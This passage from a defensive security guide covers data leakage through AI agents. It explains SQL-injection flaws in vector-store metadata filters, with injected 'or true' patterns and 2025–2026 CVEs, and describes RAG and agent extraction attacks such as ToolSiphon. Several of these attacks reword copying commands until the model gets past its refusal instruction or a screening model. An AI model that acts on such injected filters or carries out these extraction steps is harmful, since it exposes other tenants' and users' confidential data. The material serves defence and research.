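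Parsing suits agents that need to write their own SQL against full tables. The software breaks each query into its parts and accepts it only if every part is on the allowlist. Pedro and colleagues measured an average delay of 0.7 milliseconds for this check. They also tested rewriting, in which the software replaces each table in the query with the portion the user may see. A query for all orders would then return only the pharmacy customer's 40 rows. Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave out either measure. However, even a perfect parser would accept both tax queries, because they are simple reads from a permitted table.

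#### Minimum group sizes and query budgets

With a minimum group size, the software refuses any total that covers fewer than a set number of people, such as ten. This blocks a direct request for North's tax but not the subtraction. If the office has 5,000 taxpayers, the two totals cover 5,000 and 4,999 people, so the software allows both.

The office could add a rule against totals that leave out between one and nine people, which would stop the second query. But the analyst could reach the same figure through a different pair of queries. Suppose East has 800 taxpayers who paid a total of 760,000. The total for North and East is 872,000, and subtracting East's total leaves 112,000 again. The rules would allow both queries, because both groups are large and leave out thousands of people.

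To prevent this, the software has to compare each new group with the groups in earlier queries and refuse the query if the new group differs from any of them by too few people. Comparing pairs of groups still misses cases where three or more totals can isolate a person but no two can, and the number of combinations grows too fast for software to check them all. Minimum group sizes work best with groups that the office has fixed in advance, as in the merged view.

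A query budget limits how many queries a person may run. The tax example needs only two, so any workable budget would allow them. A budget of five would stop the agent from completing its seven queries on regional contributions, although North might be among the first regions it tried. The limit has to apply to the person, not the session, or the analyst can reset it by starting a new chat. Even a per-person limit doesn't stop two analysts from pooling their answers.

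#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to answers so that they reveal little about any one person. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's records are missing from D′. A procedure M that produces answers is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The condition must also hold with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection but requires more noise. With ε = 1, including a person's records can make any answer at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

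For a total, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is

b = Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one person can change the total. The tax office can fix Δ by counting no more than 200,000 of anyone's tax. With ε = 1 for each query, b is also 200,000, which is the average size of the error.

An average error of 200,000 is about 4% of the national total, so the total is still useful. Subtracting one total from the other combines their errors, and the result has an average error of 300,000, nearly three times the 112,000 that the analyst wants to find. The analyst can't tell from the result whether North's taxpayer paid 112,000 or nothing.

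The protection weakens as queries accumulate. If an analyst could run the same pair of queries 100 times with fresh noise and average the results, the error would shrink to about 32,000. The values of ε add up, so one pair uses 2 and 100 pairs use 200. The office therefore has to set a total privacy budget and stop answering when it runs out. That budget has to cover everyone who uses the data, because analysts could pool their answers.

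Software between the agent and the database has to add the noise, and the agent's role must have no access to the original table. *PIMENTO* (2026), a privacy framework for querying text, cites a 2018 study on doing this for SQL and a programming framework from 2020. The main obstacle is accuracy on small groups. Noise that barely affects the national total would put East's figure of 760,000 off by an average of 26%.

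The right combination of limits depends on what the agent does. Fixed queries are enough for the support agent, which has no reason to calculate totals across customers. An analyst's agent that writes its own SQL needs a read-only role, one statement per call and views that leave out unnecessary personal data. It also needs protection for its totals if they cover people whose individual figures are confidential. Merging groups is the simplest method when the office knows in advance which breakdowns analysts need. Differential privacy is worth its loss of accuracy when analysts have to choose their own groups.

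## Protecting metadata filters on embedding stores

The support agent searches one embedding store that holds all three retailers' documents, and only a metadata filter stops a pharmacy customer's search from returning the bookshop's documents.

Some companies rely on metadata filters alone to restrict access. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-22730 SQL Injection in Spring AI's MariaDB Vector Store* (2026) describes a financial firm that was two weeks from launching an internal assistant for policy and compliance documents. A filter on the department label was meant to limit an HR analyst to HR documents. The firm had no row-level security in the database and no second check in the application. One reason for such designs is that embedding stores offer few other access controls. Yalamarthi and Pappachan wrote in June 2026 that modern vector databases don't fully support access rules specific to each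 user.

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) put 300 invented documents from three departments into an embedding store and had users from one department ask about another's subjects. Without an access check, 98–100% of these searches returned text from the wrong department. Queries worded as prompt injections did so less often, in 62–80% of attempts, so an attacker needs only an ordinary question. With the check on, neither kind of search returned any text from the wrong department.

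That result depends on the store applying the filter it was given. In 2026, researchers found several flaws that let an attacker rewrite the filter before the store applied it.

### How a filter reaches the store

Developers often work through a framework, a library that offers the same commands for many different stores. A filter then passes through four stages:

1. The application states a condition, such as "tenant equals pharmacy". Here "tenant" is the key and "pharmacy" is the value.
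2. The framework holds the condition as a structured object, with the key, the comparison and the value in separate places.
3. A converter in the framework translates the object into the store's own query language. This may be SQL or JSONPath, a language for picking items out of structured records.
4. The store runs the resulting text along with the similarity search.

The protection is lost at the third stage if the converter just pastes the key and value between quotation marks. A quotation mark inside a value can end the quoted text early, and the store then reads whatever follows as part of the command. Converters should escape such characters, which means marking them so that the store treats them as ordinary text.

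An attacker can use a missing escape to add an alternative that is always true. In plain words, the condition changes like this:

```
intended:  tenant is pharmacy
altered:   tenant is pharmacy, or true
```

Every passage in the store meets the altered condition, but the search still returns only the top k. In a large store, the attacker therefore gets only a few passages at a time, but can choose their subject through the search phrase.

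The flaw is easy to miss in a code review. In the converter that SecureLayer7 examined, the query looked properly parameterised because it used placeholders for the embedding and the distance limit. But the framework had pasted the filter in as text, since a placeholder can stand for a single value but not for a whole condition.

### Two documents become five

*Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends*, from the security company Tenable, describes a test of Spring AI, a framework for adding language models to Java applications. The test store held five documents belonging to three tenants. A normal search for one tenant's reports returned that tenant's two documents. When the testers put query syntax into the filter's key, the search returned all five. A similar request to the delete function emptied the store.

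The application had used Spring AI's structured filter builder, which takes the key, comparison and value separately. The converter joined them into text before they reached the database, although a developer could reasonably expect the builder to work like a parameterised query.

Tenable's test application let the person searching supply the filter key. Most web applications would fix the key in their code, so the test gave the attacker more control than usual. The test is more realistic for an agent that writes its own filters, because the agent has to supply both keys and values.

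Tenable also found that the same store escaped filter values incorrectly. The store uses pgvector, an extension that adds similarity search to PostgreSQL. Its converter wrote the filter in JSONPath and placed it inside an SQL string, but escaped values by the rules of JSON, the format of the stored records. Those rules leave single quotation marks unescaped, so a quotation mark in a value could end the SQL string. To prevent this, a converter that nests one language inside another has to escape values for both.

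### The disclosures of 2025 and 2026

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity of an SQL injection flaw in the LlamaIndex framework at 9.8 out of 10 and dates its publication to 5 June 2025 (*CVE-2025-1793*, 2025). According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-1793*, LlamaIndex had pasted filter values, search terms, document IDs, and table and field names into queries. The patches escaped this input, switched to parameterised queries where the store supported them, and added checks on table and column names. Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')* lists eight affected store packages.

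On 17 March 2026, Spring AI fixed two flaws that SecureLayer7 had found. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) describes a shared converter that put filter values into JSONPath without escaping them, and lists tenant isolation among the uses at risk. The other flaw, CVE-2026-22730, was the one in the financial firm's MariaDB store. SecureLayer7 had reported it on 31 December, 11 weeks before the fix. The new code escapes values character by character. It also removes the unsafe default that the MariaDB converter had inherited, so each converter's developer now has to write the value handling explicitly.

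The March fixes protected filter values but left some filter keys unprotected. Ten days later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-22738* (2026) described a crafted filter key that could let an attacker run code on applications using Spring AI's simple built-in store. AhnLab's *Spring Product Security Update Advisory* lists another flaw from the same batch, in which filter keys for the Neo4j store could let an attacker make the server send requests.

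On 27 April, Spring acknowledged in *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) that several more converters had failed to escape keys and values. This entry almost certainly covers Tenable's findings, since the publication date and fixed versions match. Spring's *CVE-2026-40978* (2026), published the same day, describes a different kind of flaw, in which the delete function in the store for Microsoft's Cosmos DB accepted crafted document IDs. A team that had secured only its filters would have missed it.

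Spring's *CVE-2026-47835* (2026) followed on 12 June and added three more stores, where special characters in metadata filters could make them run arbitrary queries. Five days later, OSV's *LangChain4j* (2026) reported the same class of flaw in another Java framework. LangChain4j had left keys unescaped for PostgreSQL and MariaDB. For MariaDB, it escaped quotation marks in values but not the backslash, which MariaDB also treats as special. The fix escapes both characters and either quotes column names safely or rejects them.

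| Disclosed | Flaw | What was unescaped | Stores affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | LlamaIndex, CVE-2025-1793 | Values, search terms, IDs, table and field names | Eight, including Couchbase, ClickHouse and Oracle | 0.12.28 |
| 17 March 2026 | Spring AI, CVE-2026-22729 | Filter values | Stores using the shared JSONPath code | 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 |
| 17 March 2026 | Spring AI, CVE-2026-22730 | Filter values | MariaDB | 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 |
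| 27 April 2026 | Spring AI, CVE-2026-40967 | Filter keys and values | Several, including pgvector, Oracle and Couchbase | 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 |
| 27 April 2026 | Spring AI, CVE-2026-40978 | Document IDs when deleting | Cosmos DB | 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 |
| 12 June 2026 | Spring AI, CVE-2026-47835 | Special characters in filters | Elasticsearch, OpenSearch and GemFire | 1.0.9 and 1.1.8 |
| 17 June 2026 | LangChain4j, CVE-2026-55405 | Filter keys, and some values in MariaDB | pgvector and MariaDB | 1.16.3-beta26 |

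Spring AI fixed its converters a few at a time, so a team that upgraded in March could have stayed exposed until June, depending on its store. Three frameworks made the same mistake, so it would be unwise to assume that unexamined converters are sound.

None of this shows that anyone has stolen data this way. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) records no known exploits for the April filter flaw. But such a theft would be hard to notice. SecureLayer7 points out that the model works the leaked document into an ordinary answer and the database raises no error.

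### What an attacker has to control

An attacker needs some control over a key or a value to carry out any of the filter attacks. HeroDevs' *5 Spring AI CVEs Disclosed April 27 2026 Roundup and EOL Risk* notes that an application is safe from the April filter flaw if its server builds every filter from trusted constants, but is exposed if any part of the filter comes from a user's request.

An agent can expose control of the metadata filter even when the user interface has no filter field. Many developers let the model write filters, so that a question about last month's delivery complaints becomes a search limited by date and document type. Anyone who can steer the model, including an outsider who has planted text in a ticket, can then influence the filter. OSV's example of how an attacker could reach the LangChain4j flaw is a filter written by a language model.

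Attacks on metadata filters can run code as well as expose documents. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a framework for building agents, had a flaw in the filter function of its in-memory store. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-20868* (2026) explains that a crafted filter could let a prompt injection run code on the machine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) advises developers to upgrade and to avoid the in-memory store in finished products.

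Taking the tenant from the login session, as an order lookup should, doesn't solve the problem if the model still writes another part of the filter. Suppose the server adds the tenant and the model adds a topic. SQL evaluates "and" before "or", so an alternative smuggled in with the topic cancels both conditions:

```
intended:  tenant is pharmacy and topic is returns
altered:   (tenant is pharmacy and topic is returns) or true
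```

The server has written the right tenant into the query, and the search still covers all three retailers.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Crafted value | Crafted key | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised values | Blocked | Not blocked | Some stores do not support it |
| Allowlist of keys | Not blocked | Blocked | The developer must list every key the agent needs |
| Tenant condition added by the server | Not blocked | Not blocked | An injected "or" can cancel it |
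| Row-level security beneath the store | Other tenants' rows stay hidden | Other tenants' rows stay hidden | Needs a database that offers it, and can slow searches |
| Separate index per tenant | Other tenants' passages are absent | Other tenants' passages are absent | More indexes to run, and copies of shared documents |

Parameterised values and an allowlist of keys work best together, because the first protects only the values in a filter and the second only the keys. The support agent's search needs only a few keys, such as document type, product and date, so its allowlist is short. Most of the patches rely on escaping, which can do the same job as parameterised values. But whoever writes the escaping code has to know every special character in every language the text passes through, and it is easy to miss one, as LangChain4j did with the backslash.

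Any shared index needs a tenant condition set by the server, because otherwise the model could specify any tenant. Injection can still defeat this condition.

The last two remedies limit the damage when a converter fails. With row-level security, a query whose filter has become "true" still returns only the pharmacy's passages, as long as the agent's account isn't exempt and injected SQL can't change the identity the database checks.

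A separate index for each tenant gives stronger protection, because the pharmacy's index contains no bookshop passages. The server must choose the index based on the session. Each index also needs its own credentials, or injected SQL could read another tenant's table through a shared account.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three ways products set these boundaries: some managed services divide a store into namespaces, some stores have built-in tenant objects, and others separate data by a partition key. With pgvector, PostgreSQL's ordinary permissions and row-level security apply to embeddings as they do to other data.

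One index per retailer is the better choice for the support company, since the company has only three retailers and they share few documents. Each index still needs a filter, built with parameterised values and a fixed list of keys, to keep customers from reading each other's tickets.

### Filtering before and after the search

Even a correct filter can return too few results if the software applies it after the search. In the earlier example of passages A, B and C, the closest passage, A, belonged to another customer. Filtering first gave B and C. If the software finds the nearest two first, it gets A and B, removes A and returns only B.

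No unauthorised text reaches the model in either case, provided the software removes A before the model reads the results. The cost of filtering afterwards is in recall, the share of the correct results that a search finds. To keep recall up, the software has to fetch extra passages and throw most of them away. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, express the extra work as an inflation factor:

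λ = passages in the index / passages in it that this user may read

rounded up to a whole number. If the shared index holds 50,000 passages and the bookshop owns 1,000, λ is 50. A bookshop search for ten passages then has to consider about 500 candidates.

Arceo and Narsing showed that filtering after retrieval misses correct results when the system retrieves too few passages. Their system retrieved five times as many passages as it needed and then filtered them. It found all the correct results in a store of 100 passages, 10% in a store of 1,000, and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. No data leaked, but an agent using that search would tell most customers that it had no relevant documents. The test kept the number of extra passages fixed as the store grew, so a system that retrieved more would find more of the correct results but take longer.

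Filtering first can make the search miss permitted passages. To avoid comparing the query with every passage, large stores link each embedding to its near neighbours in a graph, and the search moves from one neighbour to the next towards the query. If the software ignores all the forbidden passages, it may break the links that lead to permitted ones. Some indexes therefore give each passage extra neighbours, so that a path remains after filtering.

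Researchers disagree about which products avoid the problem. Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus as stores that can apply the filter during the search. In *HONEYBEE*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) also used pgvector but treated row-level security on it as a filter applied after the search, which makes queries slower. Developers should measure recall with the real filter on the smallest tenant, because that tenant has the largest inflation factor.

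### What access control costs

In Arceo and Narsing's system, the check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, including 14 to contact the login server. When they used a commercial service, the language model took 3 to 7 seconds to answer, so users would not notice the delay from the check.

Separate indexes use more memory when groups of users share documents, because each index needs its own copy. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a million Wikipedia passages, 1,000 invented users and 100 invented roles, such as "manager" or "HR". The table compares the storage used by separate indexes with that of a single shared index.

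| How permissions were arranged | Share of documents an average user could read | One index per role | One index per combination of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Random, up to 3 roles | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× |
| Business roles, up to 3 | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× |
| Business roles, up to 9 | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× |

One index for every combination of roles is too expensive for most companies, and it made searches less than twice as fast as one index per role. These figures are for departments within a company, whose documents overlap. Tenants that share no documents need no duplicate copies, so giving each tenant a separate index barely increases storage. A company with thousands of small tenants would still have many indexes to manage, although Han and colleagues found that for small groups of passages, comparing the query with every passage is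 faster than building a graph.

HoneyBee, Zhong and colleagues' own system, is a compromise. It groups roles with similar access into overlapping indexes, copies some passages where this saves the most time, and filters out any forbidden passages that remain. At best, it was 13.5 times as fast as row-level security and used 1.24 times the memory, in searches returning 100 results under a neat hierarchy of roles. For ten results, which is closer to what an agent needs, an earlier version of the paper reports a sixfold speedup with 1.4 times the storage. With randomly assigned permissions, the speedup was only 1.3-fold, with 1.9 times the storage.

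Han and colleagues report that their own method, VEDA, ran 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee when each query used a single role. They also found a single index with filtering more efficient when a user may read a large part of the collection. Zhong and colleagues saw the same tendency in the last row of the table, where row-level security was almost as fast as one index per role. An operator whose staff can read most documents therefore gains little from splitting the index.

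### Permissions that change after indexing

A metadata filter checks the labels each document received when it entered the embedding store. If a manager later restricts the original document, the copy in the store keeps its old label until the software updates it, and until then the filter still lets people who have lost access retrieve the copy. The software usually splits a document into many passages, so it has to update the label on every one.

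Arceo and Narsing avoid the issue by assuming that ownership labels never change. This is reasonable for tenants, since a pharmacy's manual will not come to belong to a bookshop, but not for staff documents, because people change teams and drafts become confidential.

When a person changes teams, the labels don't need to change if the application looks up that person's current roles for every search. When a document's permissions change, the application must either promptly update the store or check current permissions at search time. *RAG with Access Control* (Maheshwar, 2026) takes the second approach with SpiceDB, a separate permission system, and describes checks before and after retrieval. A check before the search can supply a list of permitted documents to filter by. A check afterwards covers only the few passages found and catches stale labels, but may leave the agent with fewer results.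 Maheshwar works for AuthZed, the company behind SpiceDB, but any up-to-date record of permissions would work.

Separate indexes make some changes harder because the software may have to move passages between them. Han and colleagues argue that such a move affects only the indexes involved, while removing many passages from one large graph can break its links and force a complete rebuild.

Correcting the store doesn't remove text an agent has already retrieved. If a document becomes confidential halfway through a conversation, its passages remain in the text the model reads at each turn. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking authorisation again at every turn. The application should then drop any retrieved passage the user is no longer allowed to see.

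## Limiting what crafted queries can extract from an embedding store

A metadata filter can work as intended and still leave a collection open to copying. The support company's filter keeps customers out of each other's tickets, but any pharmacy customer may search the pharmacy's manuals and policies. A competitor with a customer account can ask the agent hundreds of questions, save the answers and rebuild the collection from them. Researchers call this an extraction attack. As with the tax office's totals, each answer may be harmless alone but damaging when combined with the others.

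Access limits still restrict what an attacker can copy. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an extraction attack on tools with permission levels. It recovered nothing above the attacker's own level, though it worked well on everything below. The same study found that 56.2% of 4,626 tools from three software ecosystems had no permissions of their own, so a user of one of them may be able to extract all the data behind it.

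### The two parts of an extraction query

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) divides an extraction query into steering text, which determines which entries the store returns, and a copying command, which instructs the model to reproduce those entries in its reply. If the command is missing, the model gives an ordinary answer in its own words. The attacker also has to vary the steering text across queries, because otherwise the store returns the same few entries every time.

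The command and the steering text can interfere with each other, since the retrieval software usually embeds the whole query. A long, fixed command pulls every query towards the same region of the store. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the command out while searching for new steering text, and attaches it only when sending the query.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, add a third component, a rewording of the command that gets past the model's refusals. They also define the attacker's aim exactly. For a store D and the set of replies R that the attacker has collected, the attacker tries to maximise

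|{d ∈ D : dist(d, r) ≤ τ for some r in R}|

Here dist is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the copy in a reply into the original document, divided by the length. The tests used τ = 0.1, so a copy counts only if it differs from the original by at most 10%. An attacker who learned every fact in a document but none of its wording would score zero, so this measure makes some defences look better than they are.

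### Why attackers spread their queries

Suppose a store holds N = 1,000 documents and returns the k = 10 closest to each query. An attacker who sends n = 100 queries gets 1,000 entries back, but the number of different documents among them depends on how far the queries overlap:

- If the queries are nearly identical, the attacker gets the same 10 documents 100 times.
- If each query returned 10 documents at random, the expected number would be N × (1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 634.
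- If no two queries overlapped, the attacker would get all 1,000.

He and colleagues tested their attack on stores of this size. From a store of medical conversations, the attack copied 26–30% in 100 queries and 37–49% in 300, depending on the model. Random draws would have copied 63% and 95%. Attackers do worse because they can't see the store, and queries about one subject keep returning the same documents.

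He and colleagues found that moving each query as far as possible from everything copied so far, to reduce the overlap, worked even worse than sending random text. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and most of that space contains no documents, so a query that moves away from known ones usually lands in an empty region. The text that software builds this way is also often gibberish. Its embedding is far from all natural writing, and the nearest documents may well be ones the attacker already has.

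Their own method sends random encyclopedia text until it retrieves a new document, then sends variations on that document to collect others on the same subject. When the variations stop producing anything new, it goes back to random text. In a test with GPT-4o mini, random text alone copied 32.5% of the store, and the full method copied 54.2%.

Coşğun and colleagues also start from text they have already copied. Their software swaps tokens in a passage until its embedding has moved a set distance. It makes six variants at different distances and sends the most distant first. Each variant must also move away from the ones before it. On five test systems with 1,000 documents each, the attack copied half the store in 208 to 997 queries. Coşğun and colleagues counted a rough match in wording as a copy, which is a looser test than He and colleagues used.

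### The KDD 2026 benchmark

Earlier studies used different stores, models and measures, which made their results hard to compare. Qi and colleagues ran six attacks against four defences on four datasets, and presented the results at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. The datasets were medical questions and answers, emails from the energy company Enron, text from the Harry Potter books and encyclopedia entries about Pokémon.

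The attacks fall into three families, which differ mainly in how they produce steering text. Random attacks ignore what earlier queries returned. Embedding-optimised attacks pick a point in the embedding space and adjust a query token by token until its embedding is close to that point. Natural-sounding attacks use a language model to write fluent text about subjects the store seems to cover. The last two columns give each attack's retrieval score, averaged over the four datasets.

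| Attack | Family | Source of the steering text | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Random | Sentences from a language model | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| Random tokens | Random | Tokens drawn from a vocabulary | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| Random embedding | Embedding-optimised | Points taken from unrelated English text | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| DGEA | Embedding-optimised | Points far from everything copied so far | 60.9 | 24.0 |
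| CopyBreak | Natural-sounding | New subjects, then continuations of copied text | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | Natural-sounding | Ordinary questions on topics that worked before | 24.5 | 31.3 |

All the attacks except IKEA used the same copying command. IKEA used none because its questions are meant to look like a normal user's.

DGEA uses the strategy that He and colleagues found so poor, yet it has the highest score without a defence. The difference is probably due to how much the attacker knew. He and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know the store's embedding model, while Qi and colleagues found that DGEA's score drops sharply unless the attacker has the same model as the store. Keeping the model secret therefore gives an operator some protection from DGEA, but very little from CopyBreak or IKEA, which did about as well with a different model.

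Queries can also overlap with each other even when they are far from the copied documents. When the researchers made each new query differ from all earlier ones, every attack improved. Without a defence, IKEA's score rose from 24.5 to 35.5, and the random-embedding attack's from 56.9 to 71.8.

### Reading the retrieval score

IKEA's score went up when the researchers added a threshold, which seems to mean that the defence helped the attacker. The reason may lie in the definition of the score, which Qi and colleagues call retrieval extraction effectiveness:

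different target entries retrieved / all entries retrieved

An attacker who wants the whole store treats every entry as a target. The denominator includes repeated entries, and it shrinks when a threshold makes the store return fewer entries.

Suppose the same store of 1,000 documents receives 100 queries with a top-k of 10, and a threshold removes six out of every ten results.

| | Entries returned | IKEA's score | Different documents retrieved |
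|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 24.5% | 245 |
| Threshold | 400 | 31.3% | 125 |

The score rises by more than a quarter while the loss falls by half. The six in ten is an invented figure, and the real one can't be calculated from the score alone. If the threshold had removed almost nothing, the attacker would have retrieved up to 313 documents. This is possible because IKEA chooses its questions based on earlier answers.

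DGEA's result is easier to interpret. A threshold can't increase the number of entries returned, so when the score falls, the number of different documents falls by at least the same proportion. In the example, DGEA would extract at most 240 different documents, down from 609. An operator testing a defence should count the different documents extracted and use the score only to compare how efficient attacks are.

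### Screening queries and telling the model to refuse

In query screening, a separate model reads each query before the search and rejects it if it looks malicious. In the benchmark, screening stopped most queries from the five attacks that had a copying command. It was ineffective against IKEA, whose questions contain nothing suspicious.

The result also depends on what the screening model looks for. Coşğun and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that checks for unsafe content, to screen queries and replies in their five test systems. It blocked between 1.2% and 40.8% of their queries, but the attack still copied 51–96% of the documents, compared with 69–97% without the guard. A stricter detector can flag harmless prompts too. In tests by He and colleagues, one called DataSentinel caught their attack on two of four models but also flagged 96.1% of a set of complicated, harmless prompts.

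Zang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 specifically to detect attempts to reconstruct a data source. This worked better than a list of forbidden words but didn't stop the attack. The word list cut the share of medical records recovered only from 82% to 77%. They point out that the attacker's purpose is visible in the sequence of queries but may not be in any single query. A better screening model can't fix that if it checks each query separately.

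A refusal instruction tells the answering model not to disclose the text it has retrieved. It adds almost no overhead and defeats crude attacks. In tests by He and colleagues on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, one such instruction stopped most earlier attacks from extracting anything. Their own attack uses a second language model to reword the command until the target complies, which took fewer than 16 trial queries on average. It still copied 34–49% of the medical store in 300 queries. In Zang and colleagues' tests on agents, a refusal instruction was the most effective general defence, but the attack still recovered 42–63% of the records.

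### Similarity thresholds

A similarity threshold works against embedding-optimised attacks because their queries don't resemble real documents. On the benchmark's medical data, the similarity between those queries and the entries they retrieved was mostly around 0.2, compared with around 0.4 for CopyBreak and IKEA.

Qi and colleagues raised the threshold in steps. A threshold of 0 changed nothing. At 0.3, the random and embedding-optimised attacks lost much of their effect, while natural-sounding attacks lost less. At 0.5 and above, nearly every attack retrieved almost nothing. But recall for ordinary users' searches fell sharply between 0.3 and 0.7. A support agent with such a threshold would often tell customers that it had no information when the answer was in the store.

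These numbers don't carry over to other systems. He and colleagues set a maximum distance of 0.85 between a query and a result, which removed about half the relevant documents. For embeddings of length 1, this corresponds to a cosine similarity of

1 − 0.85² / 2 ≈ 0.64

That is stricter than the 0.5 that stopped nearly everything in the benchmark, yet their attack still copied 24.6% of the store in the minimum 100 queries, partly because their queries imitate documents the attacker has already copied. Some embedding models also give higher scores than others, so 0.64 in one model may be a weaker match than 0.5 in another. A developer should collect real questions from users, note the scores of the entries that answered them, and set the threshold just below most of those scores. This keeps out gibberish and blocks few real questions, but it won't keep out an attacker who asks sensible questions.

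### Summaries and rewritten text

The benchmark's fourth defence instructs the model to summarise the retrieved entries and include only what the question requires. It reduced word-for-word copying for every attack that included a copying command. On an additional set of Vietnamese medical questions, the overlap in wording between the entries and the replies fell from 100 to about 4 for the random-token attack.

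Wording is only part of what a store contains. He and colleagues had a model process the retrieved documents before the answering model saw them, and compared two versions:

| Processing | Copied in 300 queries | Similarity in meaning to the original | Share of normal answers judged better than without processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Rephrasing | 36.7% | 0.97 | 37% |
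| Summarising | 0% | 0.91 | 20% |

Summarising reduced the number of copied documents to zero when copying was defined as matching text, but the summaries still disclosed most of the meaning. That may be enough for a publisher protecting the text of a book, but it does little for a clinic, because a summary that gives a patient's diagnosis discloses it as fully as the original record. Summarising also makes answers noticeably worse.

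Natural-sounding attacks are designed to work within this limit. Coşğun and colleagues tested one called RAGCrawler, which asks ordinary questions and collects facts from the answers. In 1,000 queries it reached 38–84% of the documents on the five systems, but it never reproduced more than 1% of them in wording close to the original.

An operator can instead rewrite the whole collection in advance and search only the rewritten version. In the benchmark, SAGE, a method of this kind, reduced the similarity in meaning between entries and replies more than summarising or refusal instructions did. Qi and colleagues estimated that rewriting would cost about $217 for 112,000 medical conversations and $6,100 for 517,000 emails, and would take more than ten days for each collection. A company could afford that for a stable set of manuals, but would have to keep paying to rewrite new entries in a store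 that grows every day.

Software can also compare each reply with the retrieved passages and block close matches. He and colleagues got around this by having the model write the text in a slightly altered form, which their own software then reversed. The check detected none of those replies.

### Extraction through current agents

The benchmark's answering models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and small versions of Llama and Qwen, all old by the time of the conference. Coşğun and colleagues published in November 2026, but their targets had no more than 8 billion parameters and dated from 2024. Newer models could resist these attacks better or worse. In the benchmark, the GPT models copied more text on command than the small open ones because they follow instructions more reliably. Safety training, however, reduces copying. Without any added defence, earlier attacks copied at most 11% of the medical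 store through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with up to 45% through DeepSeek-V3. The retrieval results should stay relevant longer, since they depend on the embedding model and not on the model that writes the answer.

The best evidence on newer models comes from Zang and colleagues, who attacked agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. An agent is a harder target than a plain search system because the user's words don't go straight to the store. The agent may choose a different tool, and it writes its own search phrase. It may reduce a carefully worded description of symptoms to "headache", which returns the same records as many other queries.

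Their attack, ToolSiphon, steers the agent to the target tool by using phrases that fit only that tool's purpose. An agent tends to keep names, identifiers and technical terms when it shortens a question into a search phrase, so the attack takes these details from each answer and builds the next question around them. The questions read like a normal user's and contain no command to copy.

Each agent had ten tools, and the tool under attack held 200 records. With 200 queries, ToolSiphon recovered 74.3% of the records on average, or 66.3% if the attacker knew nothing about the other tools. The strongest of the older attacks recovered 47.0% and found little new after 50 to 70 queries. ToolSiphon also worked on agents that the researchers built on the commercial platforms OpenAI's GPTs, Coze and Dify, although each agent had a refusal instruction.

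Allowing one query per record favors the attacker. As the researchers enlarged the store to 1,000 records while keeping to 200 queries, the share recovered held up until about 500 records and then declined. A 200-query attack on a company with 50,000 passages would recover a much smaller share, though possibly as many records.

*Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) extends these attacks to stores that hold more than text. *ALDEN* (2026) reports that estimating how a store's contents are distributed gives better results than earlier attacks, but its tests included no defences, and generating each query requires a dedicated graphics processor.

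There are few public reports of real thefts by this method. He et al. cite a survey of 1,331 custom GPTs, 618 of which leaked files their makers had uploaded. The 3,645 leaked files included a bank's internal audit records. These leaks were also researchers' findings, but they came from products already in public use.

### Smaller results and query budgets

The controls so far try to recognise an attack or make its results less useful. An operator can also limit how much any user receives. If a user may run B searches and each returns at most k entries, the number of different entries the user can retrieve from a store of N is at most

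min(N, B × k)

This holds however clever the queries are.

Reducing k without limiting B achieves little. He et al. varied k from 5 to 20, allowing N/k queries each time, and their attack always copied about 30% of the store. A smaller k only meant sending more queries. With a fixed query budget, halving k halves the bound, but it also leaves the agent less material to answer from.

Suppose the pharmacy's index has 20,000 passages, and each customer may run 20 searches a day with a top-k of 10. One account can then retrieve at most 200 different passages a day. An attacker with A accounts can retrieve A times as many:

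| Accounts | Most passages per day | Fewest days to copy the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1 |

Real attacks are slower than this because their queries overlap. At 20 searches a day, the 208 to 997 queries that Coşğun and colleagues needed for half of a much smaller store would take 11 to 50 days. But a patient attacker can still eventually copy everything under a daily budget. Limiting the total requires a fixed budget for the life of the account, or one that renews very slowly.

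The bound also gives little protection if one person can easily open many accounts. The pharmacy could give the full budget only to customers who have placed an order, and treat accounts that share a payment card or delivery address as one. Enforcing one budget per person is easier inside a company, because each employee has one login.

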